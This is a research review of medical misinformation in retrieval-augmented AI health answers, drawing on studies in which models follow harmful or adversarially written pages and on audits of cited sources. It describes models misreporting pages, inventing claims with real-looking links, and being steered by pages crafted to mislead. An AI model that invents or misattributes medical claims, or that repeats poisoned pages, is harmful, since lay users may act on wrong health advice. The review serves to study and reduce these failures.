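# Medical misinformation in AI answers drawn from web pages, and users who cannot check the sources

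## How AI systems answer health questions from web pages

A person with a health question can now get a written answer instead of a list of links from a search engine. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write these answers, and so does Google, which places an AI-written summary called an AI Overview above its ordinary search results. Many of these answers come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents on the question and a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) uses them to write an answer. The answer usually includes links to the pages.

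Some of those pages contain health misinformation, meaning claims that contradict the best available evidence, whatever the intention. Others are accurate but easy to misread. Most people asking are lay users, who have no clinical training and may not notice errors.

Developers added retrieval to address two weaknesses of language models. A model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which stopped on some date, and it sometimes produces fluent statements with no basis, which researchers call hallucinations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) describes RAG as partly a response to hallucination, because outside text gives the model facts to work from, including facts that were not in its training data. If reviewers publish new evidence on a drug this month, a system can find the page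 without anyone retraining the model.

Another attraction of retrieving web pages was that answers could include references. In *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, Mendel, Singh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 281 people who had used both tools for health questions and found that they rated language models as less useful than search engines. The researchers thought one key reason might be that search engines point to outside sources, while many popular models at the time gave no references or inaccurate ones, and they recommended adding references to the models' answers. But retrieval also makes the answer depend on the integrity of whatever pages the system finds, as Amirshahi and colleagues point out.

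### How many people ask AI about health

KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, interviewed 1,343 adults in late February and early March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, 29% had asked about physical health, and 16% had asked about mental health.

Other pollsters report figures from about a fifth to a third, at least partly because they ask different questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June Pew Research Center survey in which 34% of adults said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. West Health (2026) and Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 and got one in four, but that figure covers only the past 30 days, according to AP (2026). An earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, found that about two in ten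 respondents get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026).

The better evidence of growth comes from KFF (2026), which tracked the same habit over time. In a second poll, run in May, 29% of adults said they use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Mendel and colleagues had already found 32% of participants using language models for health in February 2024, but they recruited through Prolific, an online panel whose members they warn tend to be technically proficient.

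All of these figures probably understate exposure, because they count only people who chose to ask an AI tool. In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine, and KFF notes that many of them may be getting AI-written answers they didn't ask for. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, though that figure covers all subjects, not just health. By OpenAI's own count, more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day (quoted in Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*).

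For most people, AI supplements older sources of health information. YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to it first, while 24% start with a search engine and 22% with a health professional. But about a fifth of the AI health users in KFF's March poll said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for using AI, and a similar share said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Those people may have no doctor to catch a wrong answer. In Pew's survey, 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with a high school education or less, but a college degree is not clinical training.

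### One question, step by step

*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, describes a public test collection that includes the question "Will taking zinc supplements improve pregnancy?" The evidence on this question is fairly good. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, updated its review *Zinc supplementation for improving pregnancy and infant outcome* in 2021. The review pooled 25 randomised trials with more than 18,000 women and concluded that there is not enough evidence of better outcomes for women or babies. The risk ratio for preterm birth was 0.87, meaning 13% fewer early births with zinc, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.03. That range includes 1, which means no difference, so the trials cannot rule out that zinc has no effect on preterm birth. A fair short answer would be that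 zinc may make little or no difference, and that improving a poor diet as a whole would help more.

Whether a user gets that answer depends first on the query. "Improve pregnancy" could mean fewer early births, heavier babies or less sickness, and the system has to choose a meaning. Users also build assumptions into their questions. Amirshahi and colleagues wrote templates to imitate this. In one, the user says a doctor has already endorsed the treatment and asks for more information on how it works. If the zinc question is phrased this way, a system that answers only what the user asked will explain a benefit that the trials have not established.

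The next step is retrieval, in which the system searches an index, a stored copy of a large number of pages, for candidates. A standard method called BM25 scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, with more weight on rare words. Newer methods compare numerical representations of meaning. Either way, the search can only find pages in the index. The collection with the zinc question contains over a billion English pages from April 2019, so no method could find the 2021 Cochrane update in it. Live search engines refresh their indexes, but old pages stay online. One is the *Global report on preterm birth and stillbirth (3 of 7)*, from 2010, which cites an earlier Cochrane review of 13 trials. That review found a 14% reduction in preterm birth, with an interval for the risk ratio from 0.76 to 0.98, which looked like a real effect. The update's preterm-birth analysis has 21 studies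 and a similar estimate, but its interval includes 1, the value for no effect.

Ranking orders the candidate pages by relevance, but a relevant page can be false. For a question about taking zinc in pregnancy, a page that recommends it is as relevant as one that advises against it. Clarke and colleagues scored rankings on how closely they matched an ideal ordering of helpful documents (pages that agree with the medical evidence) and, separately, of harmful documents (pages that contradict it). Plain BM25 scored 0.122 for helpful and 0.144 for harmful. When one team re-sorted the BM25 results with a neural ranking model, the helpful score rose to 0.195 and the harmful score to 0.153. The model was better at finding pages on the subject, including wrong ones. People who want a false page near the top can also write it to suit the ranking model.

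The system then selects passages to put in the model's context, the text available to it as it writes. It rarely uses whole pages. In one of their experiments, Amirshahi and colleagues split each document into 512-word windows, each overlapping the previous one by 256 words, ranked all the windows and gave the model the top ten, about 5,000 words at most. Splitting a document can separate a finding from its qualifications. For instance, the zinc paragraph in the 2010 report has no date, so unless the system attaches one, the model receives a sixteen-year-old result that looks no different from a recent one.

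The model then writes an answer from the passages. If they disagree, it has to reconcile them, but the basic pipeline doesn't mark which passage rests on the stronger studies. The model can follow the wrong passage, conflate two findings, or fill a gap with something from its training that isn't in any of the passages.

The last step is adding links to sources. In some systems the model cites passages as it writes, and in others a separate program matches sentences to passages afterwards. Either method can link to a page that covers the right subject but does not contain the claim. When a paragraph has only one link, at the end, the reader also may not know which sentences the page is meant to support.

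### Four faults

Errors from any of these steps reach the user as one of four faults, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The system may repeat a source that is wrong. *Impact of maternal micronutrient supplementation on pregnancy outcomes in developing countries*, a systematic review, reports that zinc supplements significantly reduce the risk of low birth weight. But 10 of its 12 zinc studies are observational, and most of the 12 measured zinc in the blood of mothers or umbilical cords, which cannot show what a supplement would do. Cochrane's reviewers, using only randomised trials, found that zinc probably makes little or no difference to low birth weight. A model could copy the first finding accurately, link to it and still misinform the reader. Repeating the 2010 report would also misinform the reader, although the report gave a fair account of the evidence at the time.

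A model can also misreport an accurate source. In *Zinc supplementation during pregnancy*, the World Health Organization (WHO) says that zinc may help to reduce preterm births in low-income settings, and that pregnant women should take it only in the context of rigorous research. A model would misreport this position if it answered, "WHO recommends zinc to prevent premature birth."

A claim can also have no source. For example, an answer might mention a large trial in which zinc halved the rate of miscarriage, when none of the passages describes such a trial. That claim is invented, even if the system puts a link to a real page on zinc next to it.

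Finally, the model may leave out a fact the reader needs. *Effects of Maternal Nutritional Supplements and Dietary Interventions on Placental Complications*, a review of reviews, reports a pooled 14% reduction in preterm birth with zinc, but adds in the same sentence that the association was no longer significant without the studies at high risk of bias. An answer that gives only the reduction contains nothing false, and the linked page supports it. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so an omission is a fault only when the missing fact would change what a reader concludes or does. Reasonable people will sometimes disagree about whether it would.

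Comparing an answer with its cited page will expose misreporting and most invented claims. If the page itself is wrong, an answer that repeats the error will match it, so someone has to compare the page with the medical evidence. To spot an omission, a person needs some idea of what a complete answer would contain.

### The checking argument

A natural reply to all this is that the links take care of it. Nobody has to take the answer on faith, because anyone can open the cited pages and check. This checking argument sounds like a single claim, but it needs five premises:

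1. The factual statements in the answer carry a citation.
2. The cited page supports the statement.
3. The page is right.
4. The user opens it.
5. The user can judge it.

The argument fails if any one of these conditions fails. Without a citation, the user has no page to open. If the page does not support the statement, the link gives the user no evidence for it. If the page is wrong, opening it makes matters worse, because the user finds the same error again and takes it as confirmation. Even a good page does not help a user who never opens it. A user who opens the page but cannot tell a randomised trial from a survey of blood samples cannot check the evidence. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that people looking for health information may lack the medical knowledge to verify what a model tells them.

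An answer can still be correct when one of these premises fails, and many correct answers have poor links or none. But when a premise fails, users cannot rely on the links to catch wrong answers. Even if each premise held for four in five answers, independently of the others, all five would hold together for only about a third. The premises are unlikely to be independent (a user who can judge a page may also be more likely to open one), so the real share could be higher or lower.

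The four faults affect different premises. A false source makes the third premise false, and misreporting makes the second false. An invented claim makes the second false if it has a link beside it, and the first if it doesn't. An omission can leave all three true. The sentence about a 14% reduction has a citation, the cited page supports it, and the page is accurate. To notice the problem, the user has to open the page, read past the half-sentence that matches the answer, and understand why a result that disappears without the weaker studies is not a good reason to buy zinc.

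## What a model does with a false page

The third premise of the checking argument is that the cited page is right. If the page is wrong, one chance remains to stop the error before it reaches the user, because the model may have learned the correct answer in training. For example, most of a model's training text might agree that zinc does little to prevent early births, while the search returns a page recommending zinc to every pregnant woman. The model then has to produce one answer from two sources that disagree.

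Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds. A single health question can involve all three. In a context-memory conflict, a retrieved page contradicts what the model learned in training, as in the zinc case. In an inter-context conflict, two retrieved pages contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, training left the model with inconsistent answers, so it responds differently when someone rewords the question.

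### Why models tend to follow the page

Retrieval is only useful if it can change the answer. A model that always kept to its training would never repeat a false page, but it would also ignore a drug warning issued last month. So developers build these systems to use what they retrieve, and often instruct the model to do so. For example, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) told models in *HealthContradict* to answer health questions "based on the given contextual knowledge", an instruction that applies to false pages as well as true ones.

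*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions, each paired with a document that answered it. Of these, 249 were about drug doses, with documents from a reference site for clinicians. The researchers then altered the answer in each document by small or large amounts. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models switched to the document's answer 79% to 90% of the time. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, they switched 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of the time. The paper's headline figure for this error, over 60%, fits only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

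Across the whole set, models followed a document less often the further its figure lay from the answer they gave without it, and less often when they had assigned that answer a high probability. With no document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference site gave 30 mg. When the researchers changed the document to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg. This tendency gives some protection against absurd figures, but a model could still repeat a dose that is 50% too high, as GPT-4o did here, and that could hurt someone.

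### A test with helpful, harmful and adversarial pages

In September 2025, Amirshahi and colleagues published a much larger set of experiments on health questions. They took the questions from two collections built for TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where research teams test search methods on shared questions and documents. The zinc question comes from the 2021 collection, which covers treatments in general. The 2020 collection pairs questions about COVID-19, such as whether a pneumococcal vaccine can prevent it, with news articles from the early months of the pandemic. Human assessors had judged the pages in both collections for usefulness, correctness and credibility.

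The researchers kept only questions with at least one clearly helpful and one clearly harmful page. This left 27 general questions, with 229 helpful and 175 harmful pages, and 22 COVID-19 questions, with 193 helpful and 121 harmful pages. They added adversarial documents from earlier work by Bigdeli and colleagues, which were made or altered to look credible while stating something false. Some were reworded harmful pages, some were helpful pages with the facts reversed, some imitated harmful pages, and some were written from scratch to argue for the false answer.

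In the main experiment, each of six models answered each question with no document and then with one document at a time. The researchers also varied the framing, which could be neutral (asking whether the treatment works), consistent (assuming the right answer) or inconsistent (assuming the wrong one). For example, Dupixent does treat eczema, so in the inconsistent version the user said they had heard of the treatment but didn't believe in it.

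A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then recorded each answer's verdict on the treatment. Ground-truth alignment is the share of answers whose verdict matches the medical evidence. To check the grader, the researchers also had GPT-4o mini grade the answers. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 on the general questions and 0.90 on COVID-19, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Both graded only the verdict, so an answer with the right verdict and a dangerous detail would count as correct.

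The table gives the scores (in %) for neutral questions. The "strongest adversarial" columns are for pages written from scratch.

| Model | General: no document | General: helpful | General: harmful | General: strongest adversarial | COVID-19: harmful | COVID-19: strongest adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 4.4 | 70.3 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 | 80.2 | 31.1 |
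| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 0.9 | 66.2 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0 | 92.6 | 33.7 | 1.3 | 62.0 | 23.3 |
| Phi-4 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 63.7 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 0.4 | 57.9 | 19.2 |

One helpful page brought every model's score on the general questions above 92%. When the page was harmful, written by an ordinary person or publisher with no thought of AI, every model scored below 44%. Random yes-or-no guesses would score about 50%, so the models were mostly repeating the page rather than just guessing.

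What a model had learned in training made little difference once it had a harmful page. The six models scored between 63.0% and 88.9% with no document, but were all within ten points of each other with a harmful page. With harmful pages, GPT-5, the newest model, did clearly better than the rest on COVID-19 and slightly better on the general questions, but it was no safer on the general questions when the pages were the strongest adversarial ones.

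GPT-4.1's scores on neutral general questions varied widely with the type of adversarial page. It scored 61% to 63% with reworded versions of harmful pages, better than with harmful pages written by people. It scored 34.5% with fact-reversed pages, and 20.5% and 6.1% with the two kinds of imitation. Amirshahi and colleagues think the pages written from scratch did the most damage because they could be more fluent and confident without having to follow the wording of an existing page. Such pages also answer the question directly, which many real pages do not.

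These numbers look more precise than they are. The no-document scores are based on one answer per question, so GPT-4.1's 88.9% is 24 out of 27, and its lead over GPT-5 is only two questions. The interval around GPT-4.1's score with harmful pages is narrower, from 31% to 45%, but the researchers appear to have treated 175 answers as independent when they concern only 27 questions. The drop is far too large to be due to chance, but its exact size on other health questions is much less certain.

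### How the user's assumptions changed the answers

With no document, GPT-4.1 scored 92.5% on general questions that assumed the right answer, 88.9% on neutral ones and 66.7% on those that assumed the wrong answer. GPT-5 scored 85.2%, 81.6% and 66.7% respectively. Compared with neutral wording, a false assumption in the question lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 22 points and GPT-5's by about 15.

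A helpful page mostly offset the effect of a false assumption in the question. On questions that assumed the wrong answer, GPT-4.1 rose to 93.0% and GPT-5 to 98.7%. With harmful pages, the false assumption lowered scores again. GPT-4.1 fell from 50.9% on consistent questions to 32.6% on inconsistent ones, and the smaller DeepSeek model fell from 53.1% to 22.9%.

Amirshahi and colleagues say that, across models and datasets, models do best when the user's assumption is consistent with the right answer and worst when it is inconsistent, but their tables contain exceptions. With harmful pages on the general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku did best when the question was neutral. With helpful pages on COVID-19, GPT-5 did worst when the user assumed the right answer. Framing usually matters, but not always in the expected direction. The experiment also held the pages fixed. In a live search product,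 a user's assumption can change which pages the search finds as well as how the model interprets them.

### Why the models did better on COVID-19

All six models were harder to mislead about COVID-19 than about general health questions. When given a harmful page and a neutral question, GPT-5 scored 80.2% on COVID-19 and 43.4% on the general collection. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers paid special attention to COVID-19 in safety training because false claims about it had spread so widely. The general collection includes topics that few developers are likely to have focused on, such as duct tape for warts and toothpaste for pimples.

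The results offer some support for this. GPT-4.1 was no better on COVID-19 than on other topics when it had no document (86.3% against 88.9%), so the gap isn't simply due to the model knowing more answers. Milder pages in the news collection can't explain the whole gap either, since the adversarial pages written from scratch also did less damage on COVID-19. But nobody outside the companies can see what went into the training, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the protection came from work on one famous subject, and a person asking about an obscure remedy gets much less of it.

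### When the model reads several pages

A system that answers from the web normally reads more than one page, so Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one helpful page together with one harmful or adversarial page. On general questions that assumed the right answer, the model had scored 1.7% with only the strongest adversarial page. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% when the helpful page came first and 45.0% when it came second. Both scores are still less than half of the 92.5% the model scored on the same questions with no documents.

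Zhang and colleagues got more encouraging results with pairs of real web pages. Their benchmark has 920 pairs on 81 health questions, each with one correct and one incorrect page. GPT-4o scored 77.5% with no page, 97.5% with the correct page and 64.5% with the incorrect one. With both, it scored 94.5% when the correct page came first and 81.1% when it came second, still better than with no page. GPT-4.1 mini scored about the same with both pages as with none, but only 42.3% with the incorrect page alone. Pages that people wrote for other people seem easier to outweigh than pages designed to mislead.

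The two studies differ on whether the order of the pages matters, so relying on page order as a safeguard would be unwise. Amirshahi and colleagues found little effect, with a slight advantage for putting the helpful page second. In the other study, GPT-4o did 13 points better with the correct page first.

Medical training doesn't reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues compared general models with versions that other developers had trained further on medical text. When given an incorrect page, one medical model scored 60.8%, compared with 37.8% for the general model it was built on. In another pair, the medical version scored lower, at 41.5% compared with 54.7%.

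Amirshahi and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with larger pools of documents. In one test, a ranking model chose the ten best passages for each question from all the documents together. On the general questions, about 94% of the chosen passages were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 scored 13.0% on neutral questions. On COVID-19 it scored 24.9%. These low scores are weak evidence about retrieval from the web, because the collection was nothing like the web. It held six adversarial documents for every helpful one, so more than three-quarters of the documents were adversarial before ranking. The test does show that the ranking model raised that share.

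In a second test, the researchers controlled the mix of passages. When eight of the ten were helpful, GPT-4.1 often scored 100% on consistent and neutral questions, whatever kind of false material the other two contained. When eight were of the strongest adversarial type, it scored about 4% on the general questions, even when the user had assumed the right answer. The majority passages also came first in the list, so the test can't separate the effect of numbers from that of position. The percentages move in steps of about four points on the general questions and six on COVID-19, so each is based on a couple of dozen answers at most. Still, the difference is very large, and it suggests that the best place to intervene is in the choice of pages, before the model starts writing.

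### How often ordinary searches return wrong pages

Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) come closer than the evidence above to measuring how often a real system would encounter a false page. In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, they submitted 150 yes-or-no questions from the 2020, 2021 and 2022 TREC collections to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and used a language model to extract an answer from each of the top 20 results.

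Between 50% and 70% of the results gave the correct answer, and most of the others gave no clear answer. The researchers reported that 10% to 15% of the results gave a wrong answer. Among the pages that did give a clear answer, 80% to 90% were right.

They also simulated two kinds of user. One accepted the first clear answer, after looking at about two results. The other looked at about five results, collected three answers and went with the majority, but did no better. Because the simulation took every page's answer at face value, it doesn't show how well people who can judge evidence would do. It does suggest that reading more pages may not be enough.

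Seven language models, from older ones such as FlanT5 up to GPT-4, then answered the same questions without searching. They got about 80% right, more than the search results did, but their accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Even with the prompt that generally worked best, GPT-4 got only 68% of the 2021 questions right.

The researchers gave five of the models passages from Google's top results. Four of the five got worse on the COVID-19 questions, where they had already done well. The passages generally helped on the other two collections, especially for the oldest model, whose accuracy on the 2021 questions rose from 36% to over 70% with one prompt. Few of the individual comparisons were statistically significant. When the researchers supplied three passages at once, the models almost never failed if all three were correct, but accuracy fell sharply on the 2020 and 2021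 questions if all three were wrong.

Together with the results of Amirshahi and colleagues, these results give a rough idea of when retrieval helps. Suppose a system reads one page, which is harmful with probability *p* and otherwise helpful. On neutral general questions, GPT-4.1's expected score is 98.2 − 60.5*p*, which equals its no-document score of 88.9 when *p* is about 0.15. The same calculation gives a break-even point of 0.31 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. So if 10% to 15% of pages are wrong, GPT-4.1 gains little from reading one, while a model with less medical knowledge gains a lot. This fits the finding that the oldest model benefited most.

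The calculation holds only if wrong pages are spread evenly across the questions, and they probably aren't. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues examined the search results for the hard questions, those that every model had answered wrongly. In the 2022 collection, an average of 60% of the top ten results were correct across all questions, but only 4% were correct for the hard ones. In the 2020 collection, the figures were 53% and 6%. The evidence is weak because each collection had only a few hard questions. But the pattern makes sense, since models learn from the web, and a myth that dominates the web can lead to both wrong answers from the model and wrong pages from the search engine. Retrieval would then help least on the questions the model gets wrong.

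### When medical papers contradict each other

A legitimate source can also mislead. Medical research contains old findings, small studies and honest disagreements, so even a system that searches only scientific papers will retrieve some that contradict each other.

In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested five models with publicly available weights on six standard patient questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as what the medicine is for and whether it has side effects. For each question, they searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. The models answered from five abstracts at a time. In one condition these were chiefly the abstracts most similar to the question, in another those that contradicted the others most, and in a third those that contradicted the others least. The researchers compared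 each answer with the official Australian leaflet for the medicine.

They report that scores fell by 18.2% on average between the most similar and the most contradictory abstracts, and conclude that contradictions make answers less accurate. But the scores in their results table give an average fall of about 12%. About three-quarters of that fall had already occurred with the least contradictory abstracts, so much of it probably comes from using less relevant abstracts rather than from contradiction.

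The measure, ROUGE-1, is also a poor guide to medical accuracy because it counts the words an answer shares with the leaflet. "Take this with food" and "do not take this with food" share most of their words. Other measures in the study compare meaning more loosely, but none measures whether the advice is correct. The study shows that answers drift from the official wording when the abstracts change, but not how many answers become wrong.

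Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) ran a harsher test in *MedMeta*. They gave seven models the abstracts behind 81 published meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) and asked for the overall conclusion. A panel of three models, including o4-mini, which was also one of the seven, scored the conclusions from 0 to 5 against the published ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.16 with the real abstracts, 2.10 with only the title, and 1.01 when the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All seven models scored close to 1 with the reversed abstracts.

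Ha and colleagues call this a universal vulnerability. The user of a health chatbot wants an answer to a medical question, not a faithful summary of false papers. In the test, models did not distinguish between these tasks on their own, even when their training contained enough to do better. However, every study in the set had been reversed, and a model asked to summarise studies should arguably report what is in them, as a human assistant might.

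### Whether better sources count for more

A doctor who finds two conflicting pages can judge which is more trustworthy. If models did this well, a false page on a disreputable site would do less harm than the single-page experiments suggest, because those experiments did not vary the publisher. Two studies from 2026 tested how models weigh sources.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 13 models answered questions with numerical answers. The researchers then told each model that a named news site had given a certain figure, sometimes the right one, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which was measured by a score that combines several existing ratings. A site's reliability barely affected how far the models moved towards its figure, although a sensible reader would move further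 towards a figure from a reliable site. The correlation between reliability and the size of the change was at most 0.06 for any model, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Popularity had about twice the effect of reliability, but both effects were tiny.

Newer and larger models were better at judging the claim itself. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when a site contradicted it, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. But the site's reliability had no more effect on GPT-5's answers than on those of older models. Some of the progress therefore seems to come from greater knowledge of the subject, which helps little on subjects where a model's knowledge is poor.

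The models could partly identify which sites were reliable. When the researchers asked them to rate each site first, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. They made limited use of this ability when answering, even though most of the 299 American language model users in a survey agreed that a model should give more weight to reliable sources. The experiment used trivia and public statistics, and news sites instead of health sites, so models may still treat a national health agency differently from an unknown blog.

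Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied the evidence a source offers rather than its name. They showed six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One of the three scenarios concerned the prevalence of a disease. In some versions, one source backed its estimate with statistics that could not be true. In a business scenario, for example, a survey of 2,400 customers came with a margin of uncertainty 50 to 60 times too narrow for its sample size.

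When shown that claim by itself and asked to review the statistics, almost every model found the flaw. In the disease scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the specific problem 96% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. In the four-source conversation, valid statistics made a source more influential, and impossible ones produced about 74% of the same increase. In the disease scenario of that conversation, Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible figure in only 1.7% of its written reasoning, and even then it usually went on to endorse the source.

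A source gained little influence over the models by describing its method in technical jargon from the wrong field. If the method sounded right for the job, the models accepted the numbers that came with it. Telling the models to check the statistics made them rely less on some impossible figures, but it usually made them rely less on valid ones too.

A health page can cause trouble even when its method is respectable and its statistics are proper. The zinc review, for example, has both but relied mostly on observational studies. If models miss obviously impossible numbers, they may well miss a weakness that takes some training in epidemiology to see, though Pradhan and Goley did not test that directly.

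### Tests of newer models

The health experiments described here used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages are not reliable estimates of current products' failure rates. Some newer models seem to do better. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 700 multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. Each model answered without documents, with correct reference articles, and with articles altered in several ways. The prompt did not warn the models that an article might be wrong.

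With correct articles, all five scored at least 98.6%, so a test using only good documents would have found no difference between them. When the articles gave a plausible wrong answer, the scores spread out:

| Model | No documents (%) | Articles with a plausible wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 29.9 |
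| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 27.2 |

Opus 4.6 scored only four points lower than it did with no documents, while Qwen3-32B, which had the higher score without documents, lost more than 50. Knowing the right answer and keeping to it after reading a false page seem to be separate abilities, and a model's exam results don't measure the second. Opus 4.6 scored 95.0% when the system retrieved from the whole mixture of correct and altered articles, although about half of the alterations were typing errors or padding that left the right answer in place.

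This result makes it hard to claim that every model must follow a false page. But it comes from one strong model among five, and an older Claude model wrote the altered articles, which may have made them easier for another Claude model to recognize as false. Yang and colleagues also note that the exam questions were probably in the models' training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may be more likely to reject an article that contradicts that answer. For a home remedy such as duct tape for warts, however, much of the training data may have repeated the myth.

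## Which sources health answers cite, and whether they support the claims

In most of the experiments on false pages, the researchers chose what the model read, but in real products a search system chooses the pages, and the user sees only the answer and its links. Several teams audited such links in 2026. Some checked who publishes the cited pages and others checked whether the pages contain the claims, but neither check shows whether the claims are true.

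### Credible, supported and true

A cited statement can have three good properties. Its source may be credible, meaning that the publisher or page deserves belief in general. The cited page may support it, meaning that the page states what the answer says it states. And the statement may be true. Each can hold without the other two, as some made-up answers about zinc show:

- An answer says that WHO recommends zinc to every pregnant woman and links to WHO's page on zinc. WHO is a credible source, but its page does not say this, and the statement is false.
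- An answer says that zinc guarantees a full-term birth and links to a supplement shop that makes the same promise. The page supports the statement, but the shop is not a credible source and the statement is false.
- An answer says that zinc probably makes little or no difference to low birth weight and links to the same shop, whose page promises heavier babies. The statement is true, but the source is not credible and contradicts it.

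An answer can quote a credible source accurately and still be out of date. For example, the 2010 report on preterm birth came from a credible source, but a later review superseded its result on zinc.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. An ordinary list of links often establishes only that the sources exist, and sometimes fails to establish even that. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that search the web and found that 2.1% to 15.5% of each model's citations pointed to pages that were no longer accessible. The figure was above 14% for both of Google's models.

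### Who publishes the cited pages

Some cited pages belong to companies with something to sell. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, and his colleagues asked six chatbots about stem cells as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. One question was "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They ran 540 queries, using five locations (London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto), and collected 5,025 links.

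Of these links, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses that sell treatments to consumers. Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, news media for 11.9%, community organisations for 9.7%, and government and other public institutions for 3.7%. The for-profit share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

Snyder says that many of the stem cell businesses make unsupported claims about treating these conditions. But the percentages count links rather than false statements. A chatbot can link to a clinic in an answer that calls the treatment unproven, and a clinic's page can describe a condition accurately. The researchers also picked a subject on which many companies sell unproven treatments, so the figures are weak evidence about answers on other subjects, such as ear infections.

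The sources look better for everyday questions. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in January 2026 and asked it to include links. They classed 75.7% of the 615 cited sources as institutional, including medical institutions (30.6%), government resources (19.3%) and peer-reviewed journals (5.7%). Their generous definition also includes news media and Wikipedia, which was the most cited source at 10.7%. If Wikipedia is not counted as institutional, the share falls to 65%.

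The other 24.3% were split about equally between commercial health information sites and the websites of professional practices. The practice websites, at 11.9%, are the category closest to the one that Snyder's team put at 24% for ChatGPT. Commercial information sites are a weaker match because they can earn money from advertising without selling treatments. The stem cell questions therefore seem to have drawn about twice the share of links to people selling care, though the two teams sorted their sources by different rules.

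Llama and Grok had the same web to search, so the web alone can't explain the gap between them. To find out what causes such gaps, Seo and colleagues put 11,200 questions to each of the ten models, which came from five companies. The questions came from 28 expert communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites covering subjects from medicine and law to programming. A language model then rated whether each cited page was a suitable type of source for the subject. For a medical question, for example, an official institution rates well and a personal blog doesn't.

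By this standard, 27.1% of citations were unsuitable. For most models, the rate in medicine, finance and other fields where bad information can do serious damage was nearly double the rate in the remaining fields. Models from the same company cited similar types of sources even when they differed greatly in size, and company accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability between models. Five companies are a small sample, but the result suggests that a company could improve its sources more by changing its search system than by training a larger model. It also fits the finding that models themselves give very little weight to a source's reliability.

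### How a page written to rank reaches the answer

The stem cell study suggests one way that poor sources get into chatbot answers. Of the for-profit links, 17.3%, or about 200, went to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for people with autism. These clinics don't sell stem cells, and nobody had asked the chatbots about the therapy. The researchers believe the clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches, a practice known as search engine optimisation.

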